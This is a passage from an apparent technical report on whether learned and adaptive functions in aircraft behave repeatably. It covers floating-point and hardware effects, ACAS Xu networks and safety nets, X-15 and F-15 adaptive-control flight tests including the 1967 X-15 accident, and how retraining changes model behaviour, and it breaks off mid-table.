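A GPU can split a long sum among many processing units. If the program adds the partial results in whatever order the units finish, the last digits of the total may vary from run to run. Software libraries also offer several versions of the same operation and may select the fastest for the chip in use. Engineers can fix both the version and the order, though this usually makes the program somewhat slower.

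Another remedy is to use integers, which give the same sum in any order unless the total overflows. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, describe a compiler for an FPGA design that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds up the products in 32 bits. The largest possible product is 16,384, so a sum of up to about 131,000 products cannot overflow. The compiler is also meant to make each step traceable and the execution time more predictable. They have run it only in simulators, on a small network that reads handwritten digits, so the improvement in timing still needs testing on hardware.

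Particles from cosmic rays can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in single precision, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸. The weight estimator's computer compares the network's weights with a stored checksum at power-up, which would detect a bit that had already flipped but not one that flipped an hour later. Error-correcting memory and repeated checks can cover the rest of the flight. Conventional software is also exposed. In 2025, Airbus had many A320s return to earlier software because of concern that radiation could corrupt flight-control data.

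A frozen network with internal memory can give different outputs for the same sensor readings, depending on earlier inputs, and a pilot cannot see what it has stored. The weight estimator is a recurrent network, so it has this kind of memory. It processes 25 successive samples of 14 flight parameters, taken twice a second. The engineers set the memory to zero before each estimate, so earlier flights do not affect the result.

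**Random sampling.** A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a separate program usually picks one at random. If the probabilities are 60% for "left" and 40% for "right", the same frozen model with the same input will produce "right" about four times in ten. The weights do not cause this randomness, and engineers can remove it by always choosing the most probable word, or make it repeatable by starting the random number generator from the same value each time. This may soon matter in practice for EASA, whose draft Issue 03 reportedly covers language models.

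### Carrying a trained model onto aircraft hardware

Engineers train a model on powerful workstations and transfer it to a much smaller computer in the aircraft. The two machines may produce different outputs from the same input, even if each is deterministic, so Agogino and colleagues want evidence of performance for both the trained model and the executable version made from it.

Cima and colleagues describe the ideal as identical outputs for identical inputs on both machines, and explain why this is hard to guarantee. The training software is very large. TensorFlow, a popular framework, contained more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021. Operations with the same name may also treat the edge of an image differently in different frameworks.

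Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, work out how much disagreement is acceptable. Their idea is that the aircraft version may differ from the trained model as long as it still meets every requirement that the trained model met. Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained model's answer and f₂ the aircraft version's answer. Then

max |f − f₂| ≤ max |f − f₁| + max |f₁ − f₂|

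The worst error in the aircraft is at most the worst error of the trained model plus the largest difference between the two versions. For an early version of the weight estimator, the trained model's worst error was 0.55 on its own output scale and the designers allowed 1.0, which left room for a difference of about 0.44. Valot and colleagues derive similar limits for other measures, such as the average error, and apply the strictest, which was 0.008 for this model.

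They also distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can specify a network. The first gives only the mathematics. The second adds the number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it. The third adds the exact order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth adds the use of registers and special instructions on a particular processor. Two versions are certain to agree bit for bit only if they match at the fourth level.

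The team compared the versions on 4,288 samples. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model for several number formats. The first row was measured on the T1042, an avionics processor, and the others come from a server.

| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point (T1042) | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
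| bfloat16 (shortened 32-bit) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference was about 11,000 times smaller than the limit. The trained model's average error was 0.053, roughly 75,000 times the difference, so the move to the T1042 added practically nothing to the errors a crew might notice. The samples do not prove that the difference stays this small for every possible input, and Valot and colleagues leave that proof to later research.

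A second model, which estimates loads on the aircraft, gave the same difference of 0.0000007 on the T1042. For this model, bfloat16 and the 14-bit integers failed along with the two shortest integer formats. The bfloat16 and 14-bit failures are puzzling because their printed differences of 0.01 are within the model's limit of 0.015. Rounding in the table may explain the discrepancy.

Both models estimate a quantity, while a function such as the traffic advisory chooses the answer with the best score. If its scores changed by at most 0.0000007, the displayed answer could change only when the best two scores were within 0.0000014 of each other, which would happen in few encounters. If 12-bit integers changed the scores by up to 0.02, the answer could change when the best two were up to 0.04 apart, and a pilot might well meet such a case.

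In 2025 the team regarded bit-for-bit agreement as a hard constraint and wanted to avoid it. A year later, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* made it a requirement. The engineers tried nine combinations of processor, compiler, number format and settings, and eight reproduced the trained model's output exactly on all 2,110 test samples.

The ninth failed because the compiler used an instruction called fused multiply-add. Normally a processor multiplies two numbers, rounds the result, adds a third number and rounds again. The fused instruction rounds only once, at the end. With three-digit decimal arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 normally comes to 0.01, because the product 5.6088 first rounds to 5.61. The fused instruction gives 0.0088, which is more accurate but differs from what the trained model gave. When the engineers told the compiler to avoid the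 instruction, the outputs matched.

To identify a frozen function exactly, the configuration record has to include the compiler and its options as well as the weights. Two aircraft with the same weights and processor could still produce slightly different numbers if their software was compiled with different settings.

Camera systems pose a harder problem because their networks are much larger. Cima and colleagues estimate that detecting objects in 12-megapixel images six times a second can take around ten trillion operations a second and a hundred million weights. Engineers often reduce the load by quantization, which replaces the network's numbers with integers from a small set. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and are limited to 256 evenly spaced values, those values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can change each weight by up to about 0.004.

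The quantized network is a different function from the one the engineers trained. It can still be deterministic, and integer arithmetic may make that easier to achieve. Cima and colleagues warn that quantizing after training may invalidate properties the original network had. One remedy is to simulate the rounding during training, so that the network adapts to it before anyone tests the final version. A pilot who has practised on a simulator running the original network would need to know whether the aircraft carries the quantized one.

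### Repeatable execution and statistical requirements

The claim that neural networks are "non-deterministic" often confuses determinism with how the weights were produced. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, for example, uses the ordinary definition of determinism and then states that a trained neural network does not meet it. That is false for a frozen feedforward network on a suitable processor, and the helicopter tests contradict it for a recurrent network too. The paper's explanation is that nobody derives a network's weights from its requirements, but that is a separate issue from determinism. It also mentions random sampling, which does make the output of language models vary but plays no part in a weight estimator or a collision-avoidance network.

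The link between requirements and behaviour is statistical. The weight estimator's designers say they cannot specify the correct output for a given input, because no simple formula connects the flight parameters with the weight. They instead require an average error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and they measured 1.9%. For a helicopter with a maximum of 5,000 kilograms, the average error would have to be below 150 kilograms. The estimate might still be 20 kilograms off for one takeoff and 400 for another, but replaying either recording a thousand times would give the same estimate and the same error each time.

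A deterministic function can still seem random to the people using it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical camera-based classifier that finds and reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. Its network has frozen weights and must detect signs with an average precision above 95%. If it misses 4% of the signs, it will fail on the same images every time, rather than having a 4% chance of missing each sign.

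A pilot may taxi past the same sign every morning, but the camera never captures quite the same image, because the light, distance and angle vary slightly. If the sign is near the limit of what the network can recognise, it may appear on the display on Monday and be missing on Tuesday. An engineer with both images can reproduce each result, but the pilot, who sees only that the system reads the sign on some days and not on others, might reasonably call it non-deterministic.

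*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), which reports on an earlier industry project involving Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others, describes the difficulty more accurately. It says that machine learning needs new assurance methods partly because nobody has explicitly specified what the function should do. The project also expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be systems that are trained during development and do not learn in service. A network can be fully repeatable and still lack a specification detailed enough to define what it should do in each case.

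Inconsistent outputs and wrong outputs need different remedies. If outputs vary between identical runs, engineers can make the software always add the numbers in the same order, or protect the memory. If the network is repeatable but wrong too often, they need better data, more tests or a different model. A supplier that demonstrates bit-for-bit agreement has shown that the aircraft version faithfully copies the original, including all its mistakes.

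### The ACAS Xu networks

In collision avoidance, unusually, researchers do have a detailed specification. The designers of ACAS X used a computer to score every possible advisory in every modelled situation, and the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the resulting tables at hundreds of gigabytes in raw form, and even a much reduced table for ACAS Xu at more than two gigabytes. A recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space.

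Christensen and colleagues, all at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), work with two simplified public versions of the system. The horizontal one, HCAS, uses 40 small networks. The computer selects a network according to the time left until the closest approach (eight values) and the previous advisory (five values). That network takes the other aircraft's range, bearing and relative heading and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The vertical version, VCAS, has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Their inputs are the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft and the time to closest approach.

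#### Reversals near a boundary

Functions like these can reverse their advice after a tiny change in the input. Suppose another aircraft is approaching almost head-on, and near that position the invented traffic advisory computes

score for "turn left" = 1.80 + 0.05 × bearing

score for "turn right" = 1.80 − 0.05 × bearing

with the bearing in degrees to the right of the nose. At 0.1 degrees to the right, the scores are 1.805 and 1.795, and the display shows "turn left". At 0.1 degrees to the left they change places, and the display shows "turn right". Each score has moved by only 0.01, so a function that is both deterministic and robust has reversed its advice. If the display rounds both bearings to zero, the pilot cannot tell which answer will come.

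Real collision-avoidance logic reduces this problem by taking the previous advisory into account. It excludes some abrupt changes, such as a climb advisory immediately after a strong descent advisory, to keep the advice consistent within an encounter and limit the pilot's workload. Because the next advisory depends partly on the previous one, a pilot cannot predict it from the positions of the two aircraft alone.

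#### Proving properties and finding counterexamples

Testing a network at many points leaves the space between the points unexamined. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, for example that the network never gives "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. It uses the fact that each layer applies the function max(0, ·), so every neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its sum unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the network is a linear function, which a computer can analyse exactly. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, so a solver has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

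According to Christensen and colleagues, Reluplex was the first solver of its type for deep networks. Researchers used it to check early ACAS Xu networks against a set of ten properties. Such a solver either proves a property or returns a counterexample, an input for which the property fails, and Reluplex produced both proofs and counterexamples. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. A proof also covers only the property specified, so a network could satisfy all ten and still disagree with the original table in thousands of other situations.

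Christensen and colleagues looked for every such disagreement on the table's grid. Each HCAS network has 53,792 grid points, and each VCAS network has about four million. They trained the networks on all the points and then compared every answer with the table. The HCAS networks agreed at 99.65% of the points and the VCAS networks at 97.77%, which leaves roughly 7,500 wrong answers across the HCAS networks and more than 800,000 across the VCAS networks. Some of these may be harmless differences between weak and strong advice, while others could in principle send an aircraft the wrong way.

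#### Safety nets

A safety net corrects these errors with a second, smaller table that stores the correct advisory only for the inputs the network gets wrong. In flight, the computer checks this table first. If the current situation is there, the computer uses the stored advisory, and otherwise it runs the network. The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, but a poorer network needs a larger table of corrections.

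The complete HCAS system takes up 4.76 mebibytes and the VCAS system 222.83, nearly all of it corrections. An answer took less than 50 microseconds on average on a workstation processor, and collision avoidance needs about one answer a second. The storage figures are a poor guide to the size of a certified product, because HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, according to Christensen and colleagues.

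The guarantee also covers only the grid points. In flight, the computer rounds each measured situation to the nearest one before looking up the advisory. HCAS has 41 values for bearing, which would be nine degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. A bearing of 4.4 degrees would then be rounded to 0 and one of 4.6 degrees to 9, so a change of 0.2 degrees would change the advisory if the table has different advice for those two points. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring scores. Earlier safety-net research proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for a single time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. No proof so far covers both the full range of situations and the spaces between the grid points.

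Safety nets would let a manufacturer replace a network without changing the system's advice at any grid point, though Christensen and colleagues do not present this as a purpose of their work. They trained each network five times and kept the best. Another training run would produce different weights and errors, but it would also come with its own table of corrections, so the advice at those points would stay the same. Anything a pilot had learned about the advice there would still hold, which is rarely the case when a manufacturer retrains a learned function.

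The method needs a complete table of correct answers, which most learned functions lack. The runway-sign classifier, for example, takes colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each image consists of 49,152 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so nobody could list the correct answer for every possible image.

Even a system that uses a table instead of a network can give advice that a pilot cannot predict. The original collision-avoidance table is deterministic, and its entries can all be inspected by engineers and do not change by themselves. But the table came from an optimisation over millions of situations, and a pilot could not memorise it or follow the arithmetic in a network. Pilots can more easily learn the regularities that designers impose on the advice, such as the rule against a climb immediately after a strong descent.

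## Flight tests of controllers that adapt and of models retrained between flights

Since the late 1950s, test pilots have flown aircraft with adaptive controllers, which change their own settings in flight, as a model that learns in service would. More recently, military test aircraft have carried learned agents that engineers changed on the ground between flights, which is closer to the updates that aviation authorities would accept. The reports on adaptive controllers contain more detail on what pilots noticed and missed.

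### How an adaptive controller works

Suppose a pilot moves the stick to ask for a certain pitch rate, the speed at which the nose rises or falls. The controller contains a reference model, a short formula that gives the pitch rate qₘ an ideal aircraft would have at each moment after the request. It subtracts the measured rate q and moves the control surface in proportion to the difference:

surface command = k × (qₘ − q)

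According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15 rocket aircraft used a reference model with a time constant of half a second in pitch. If the pilot asked for a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second, the target pitch rate was about 3.2 degrees per second after half a second and 4.75 after a second and a half.

The best gain depends on the aircraft's speed and the density of the air. At high speed in dense air, a small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply, while near the edge of space the same movement does almost nothing. If a degree of tail movement becomes one-fifth as effective, k has to become five times larger to give the same response. Engineers can calculate suitable gains in advance for each speed and altitude, but an adaptive controller finds them in flight.

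The X-15's controller, the Honeywell MH-96, raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. NASA called this the critical gain. A filter picked out the frequency of that oscillation, and the controller compared its size with a preset limit. In Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the comparison is

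y = |filtered signal| − limit

The controller lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. The gain therefore depended on the oscillation, while the reference model set the target for the aircraft's motion. In the F-15 that NASA flew four decades later, the controller changed its weights directly in response to the difference between the aircraft's motion and the reference model's.

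A pilot cannot see the adaptive gain, which depends on what happened earlier in the flight. After a minute of turbulence, the same stick movement at the same speed and altitude may produce a slightly different response. But the MH-96 had only one adaptive gain for each of pitch, roll and yaw, and each stayed within fixed limits and followed an unchanging rule. Retraining a network can change thousands of weights without any such rule relating the new behaviour to the old, so experience with adaptive gains is only a rough guide to how pilots would judge a retrained function.

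### What X-15 pilots noticed

A B-52 bomber released the X-15 at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 could then climb above 350,000 feet and glide back to land, all in about twelve minutes. Only one of the three X-15s had the MH-96, which flew 65 times from December 1961. The other two had conventional controllers with fixed gains, so NASA could compare them with the MH-96.

The MH-96 kept the aircraft's response nearly constant over a very wide range of conditions, but in most phases of flight pilots rated it and controllers with fixed gains similarly. The MH-96 held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, at 0.5. With fixed gains the ratio varied but stayed above 0.3, and pilots could not tell the difference. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that pilots adjust the stick until the aircraft does what they want, usually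 without noticing how far they have moved it.

This explanation applies to tasks in which the pilot can continuously correct the response. With a traffic advisory, the pilot instead receives a finished answer and may have only seconds to act on it.

The MH-96 was clearly better than fixed-gain control during reentry, when conditions changed fastest. It damped out most oscillations before the air became dense, while in the fixed-gain aircraft they often continued into the phase where a badly timed correction could make them worse. One X-15 pilot wrote that the adaptive system "inspired confidence" and left time for checking the instruments and even for "sightseeing".

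Pilots noticed that some familiar cues were missing. Lowering the landing gear normally pushes the nose up or down, a cue that the gear has moved, but the MH-96 cancelled this motion. The nose also no longer dropped as the aircraft slowed. After levelling off to land, pilots of the fixed-gain X-15s kept pulling back on the stick as speed fell, but pilots of the adaptive one had to push forward, which felt unnatural. They began setting nose-down trim before levelling off to make the stick feel more familiar.

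Thompson and Welsh attribute these effects mainly to the rate-command design, in which the stick sets a rate of rotation, and not to the changing gains. A controller with the same design but frozen gains could have surprised pilots in the same ways. The pilots adjusted with practice, though some who had come to like the system distrusted it again after a bad experience.

The gain was seldom at its critical value, but pilots usually could not tell. The system also compensated for some of its own faults. In 65 flights it had two persistent failures that affected its performance, and pilots detected only one. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed components that pilots had not noticed. This compensation is an advantage in everyday flying, but pilots may not notice that the system has less margin than before.

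Some errors in the gain were more serious. Turbulence, vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements could contain the frequency that the MH-96 monitored, and so lower the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, and then the gain rose too far. As a result, the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. NASA published a recording of one incident, which began with "a rather modest pitch control command" combined with some roll.

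### The fatal flight of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the adaptive X-15 on a flight planned to reach 250,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet. The arcing caused electrical noise that lasted nearly three minutes and repeatedly drove down the adaptive controller's gains.

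Lower gains would have mattered little in denser air, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at the minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for control surfaces. Because a high gain normally meant thin air, the controller switched the rockets on when the average gain rose to the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%. On this flight the noise pushed the gain below 60%, and the rockets were off for most of the highest part of the flight.

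Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that the rockets had switched off. According to Thompson and Welsh, the control surfaces were still effective when this first happened, so he would not have felt a loss of control. Later, the rockets happened to come back on just before each manoeuvre in the flight plan, and the aircraft responded. Adams's most recent experience therefore suggested that the controls were working.

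Adams also reported warning lights for a computer and the instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, which he re-engaged within about five seconds. Ground controllers acknowledged the warning lights and kept telling him he was in good shape. Their telemetry had been erratic since the noise began.

Adams had also switched the main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. When he took over the rockets manually with the left-hand stick, his inputs were consistent with reading the display as if it were in its normal mode. He turned the aircraft further away from its flight path. The automatic rocket control would have resisted this movement, but it was off. At 240,000 feet on the way down, the aircraft was flying sideways and entered a spin.

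During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signal that should have reduced the gains, and the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived into denser air, where the gains needed to fall, but the pitch gain stayed high. The tail surfaces began to swing at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, covering 20 degrees in about 0.8 seconds with each swing. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft began to break up 24 seconds after leaving the spin.

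Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the oscillation of the tail destroyed the aircraft. They fault managers for not requiring environmental tests of the experiment, and ground control for not ending the mission when malfunctions appeared. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as he was supposed to. His workload by then was extremely high. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also point to oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface.

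The adaptive gain was therefore one of several causes, but it contributed twice, first by switching off the rockets and later by sustaining the oscillation. Thompson and Welsh write that the system "functioned as designed" and that the design had not accounted for this combination of conditions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, the accident was still the only one in aerospace flight to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few such vehicles had flown, so this is weak evidence of how safe adaptation is.

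Dydek and colleagues argue that a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. In a simulation of the X-15 and its MH-96 controller, they removed 80% of the control effectiveness on the right side of the tail 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted off heading, spun and dived. When they replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability they could prove mathematically, the aircraft recovered. They conclude that such controllers would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe.

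That conclusion is too strong. They assumed that the electrical noise caused a lasting loss of control on one side, but the recordings that Thompson and Welsh published show falling gains and rockets switching off. Their model also could not reproduce the recovery from the spin. Most importantly, they replaced the pilot with a simple feedback formula that keeps the aircraft on the planned path and cannot misread a display, so the simulation leaves out Adams's misunderstanding of what the aircraft was doing.

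### Networks that learned in flight on the F-15

NASA later tested neural networks on a heavily modified F-15. In the first system, which Tech Briefs describes, a network estimated how strongly the aircraft responded to its controls and to changes in its motion. A separate algorithm used those estimates to compute the controller's gains in flight. Engineers had trained the network beforehand, so the gains could change with flight conditions without the network learning anything new.

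In early 2006, NASA began flying a different system whose networks did learn in the air. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each was little more than a weighted sum of six to ten inputs, which it added to the command of an ordinary controller. Leaving out a term that restrained the weights from growing too large, the learning rule was

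change in weight = −G × error × input × 0.0125 seconds

where G sets the speed of learning and the calculation ran 80 times a second. If G were 0.5, the error 0.4 and the input 1, the weight would move by 0.0025 at each step, or 0.2 in a second. The engineers limited the weights and added dead zones, which stopped the learning when errors were small. They set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they had seen while flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator.

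To test the system, NASA simulated a jam in the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. With one side jammed, pulling the stick produced half the intended pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. Two project pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Without a simulated failure, both gave a 2 for precise tracking.

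| Stabilator jammed at | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal trim position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in both |

#### Learning to fly a constant fault

Pilot A rated the aircraft twice without adaptation, on different days but with the same failure and the same task. On first encountering the failure, the pilot called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" and gave it a 5. On the later day, the rating improved to 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes infer that both pilots learned to fly the damaged aircraft as they became familiar with it. They also observed that during the formation task the pilot unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to counter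 the unwanted roll.

This is modest but direct evidence that pilots can get used to strange behaviour that stays the same, without working out a rule for it. It comes from two test pilots who knew about the failures in advance and had continuous feedback from the aircraft, which makes a pattern much easier to learn than rare, separate advisories would.

#### When adaptation made handling worse

The adaptation helped in some cases. With the stabilator jammed 2 degrees from trim, pilot A found the aircraft more responsive when adaptation was on, and analysis showed about 30% less unwanted roll when the pilot moved the stick in pitch. But with adaptation on, pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain the oscillation.

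Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem by holding the weights from the end of each flight test constant in a mathematical model. One weight had grown to reduce the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but this had also distorted the roll response. A larger value of another weight would have corrected the distortion, but that weight hardly changed because the errors during the oscillation stayed within the dead zone. A smaller dead zone might have allowed the correction, but it would also have made the system learn from unimportant errors.

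Both pilots flew the same software with the same failures, but the networks ended up with different weights. In the two cases with oscillation, moving the stick sideways caused a small pitching motion in the opposite direction to that in the other four. A pilot's style of flying can affect the errors a network learns from, so two pilots may end up with aircraft that respond differently, and pilot B's experience would then be a poor guide to pilot A's aircraft. Airliners that each learned separately could also come to respond differently from one another.

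In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues report that, with the stabilator jammed at trim, ratings averaged 4 without adaptation and 5 with it. They caution that a firm verdict would need more ratings. The second average appears to combine pilot A's 3 with pilot B's 7, so it describes neither pilot's experience well. Adaptation worked better for another kind of failure, in which NASA changed how two small forward wings moved to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers that case, and Burken and colleagues report that the networks generally improved pitch performance significantly.

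The team then redesigned how the network learned. One input to the old version came from the same error that drove the learning, so its weight tended to grow in one direction even when errors were tiny. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer produced errors that no weight could remove, which encouraged further growth. The new version dropped that input, slowed the learning, made the weights decay over time and used a single dead zone for each axis. Burken and colleagues report that it performed significantly better with failed control surfaces than either the old version or no adaptation, but they leave detailed results on handling to later reports.

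### Later tests and agents changed between flights

NASA later tested simpler adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18. It compared the simplest, which adjusted one number in pitch and one in roll, with two more complex versions and a controller that did not adapt. Two pilots flew them with simulated failures, including loss of stability and unwanted coupling between pitch and roll. Test pilot James Less and other NASA staff say the aim was to make flight safer after structural damage or the failure of a control surface. Engineers can more easily trace a change in handling to its cause with the simplest controller because it adjusts so few numbers, though the pilot still can't see them.

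The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying learned combat agents in December 2022 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. Engineers changed the software between flights. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This figure does not separate retrained agents from changes to the software around them. It also does not measure how much an agent's flying changed, since a retrained model can behave quite differently without any change to its code.

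Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on engagements with a crewed F-16 in September 2023. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to use the switch during these dogfights. This is good evidence of safety under test conditions, but it does not show that the pilots could predict what the agent would do, because they might also have left it on when its actions were unexpected but harmless.

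Learned agents have since flown on other crewed aircraft. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent three times on a Gripen E fighter with a pilot on board. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range combat exercises and advised the pilot when to fire. In the last flight, the opponent was a real aircraft.

Flights like these could also test how well pilots anticipate the agent's actions. The safety pilot would say before each manoeuvre what the agent was about to do, and researchers would compare the accuracy of those predictions before and after a software change. Pilots who fly with the agent every day and know what the engineers have changed would probably predict its actions better than an airline pilot who has read a short notice about an update.

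## Experiments on models: what retraining changes in behaviour

Researchers outside aviation have measured how a model's behaviour changes after an update by running two versions on the same inputs and comparing their answers. DARPA's count of changed lines of code did not measure this for the X-62A's agents. Most of the models studied classify images or answer written questions, so the results are a poor guide to any particular cockpit function. But the changes come from how engineers train networks, and avionics manufacturers use much the same methods.

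### Measuring the difference between two versions

In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate*, defined churn as the share of inputs on which two models disagree:

churn = P[f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)]

Engineers can measure churn without knowing the correct answers. The negative flip rate also requires the correct answer y. As Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it, it is the share of all inputs that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong:

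negative flip rate = P[f_old(x) = y and f_new(x) ≠ y]

Backward compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

backward compatibility = P[f_new(x) = y | f_old(x) = y]

Suppose engineers retrain the hypothetical traffic advisory system and run both versions on 10,000 recorded encounters for which they know the correct advice. Errors fall from 500 to 400 because the new version corrects 300 of the old errors but makes 200 new ones.

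| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The negative flip rate is 200/10,000, or 2%, and backward compatibility is 9,300/9,500, or 97.9%. Churn is at least 5%, because 500 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. It could be as high as 7%, because the advisory has three possible answers, so the two versions may give different wrong answers in the 200 encounters they both get wrong.

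Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but half of the new version's errors are in situations where the old version was right and pilots had learned to trust it. None of the old version's 500 errors would have misled a pilot who knew exactly where it failed. After the update, 200 errors would mislead that pilot, who would also reject good advice in the 300 encounters that the engineers had repaired. No real pilot knows a function that well, but pilots who have learned more about the old version's faults have more to unlearn.

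Accuracy figures alone do not show how much has changed. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a 90% accurate model replaced by one that is 91% accurate. Churn can be as low as 1% if the successor keeps every correct answer, but it is 19% if the two models never make a mistake on the same input. For the traffic advisory, the same reasoning gives a range from 1% to 9%.

### Why equally accurate models disagree

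*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Engineers then can't use the test results to choose between these models, even though the models may behave very differently on other data.

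Suppose nearly all the training encounters for the traffic advisory involved aircraft closing at about 300 knots. A network could learn to advise a turn when the other aircraft is within 3 nautical miles, or when it is less than 36 seconds away. At 300 knots the two rules give the same advice, so test encounters from the same source cannot distinguish them. A delivery drone 2 nautical miles ahead and closing at 60 knots is two minutes away. A network that learned the distance rule would advise a turn, while one that learned the time rule would show "no action". Which rule a network learns may depend on the random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

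D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with identical code and data, changing only the random seed. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Yet pairs of models disagreed on an average of 16% of the images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. Many of those disagreements were between two wrong answers, since the models were right only about 26% of the time.

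The models also differed in their accuracy on damaged images. When the researchers heavily pixelated the photographs, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its value on clean images. A model's score on clean images did not predict its score on damaged ones. Two models for detecting eye disease, trained identically except for the seed, had similar confidence patterns on images from camera types in the training data but diverged on images from a type missing from it. Similarly, two versions of an avionics model that agreed in every test with an aircraft's old sensor might disagree when a new one is fitted.

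Engineers can influence how much the random seed affects a model's behaviour. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling the examples, or randomly switching off some neurons during training, produced models that were more accurate on average and more consistent with each other. With other settings, models that performed almost equally well gave conflicting answers on up to about half the cases.

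Adding training data can also change behaviour in situations the new data doesn't cover. A network uses the same weights for many situations, so when the training program adjusts them to fit new encounters with drones, the border between "turn left" and "no action" may also move for airliners. Ordinary training doesn't require the network's answers for airliners to stay the same.

### What researchers found when they updated models

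Yan and colleagues tried several kinds of update on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives error rates and negative flip rates as percentages of all test images. For the last row, they tested both versions only on the 500 categories that the old version was trained on.

| What changed | Old error | New error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
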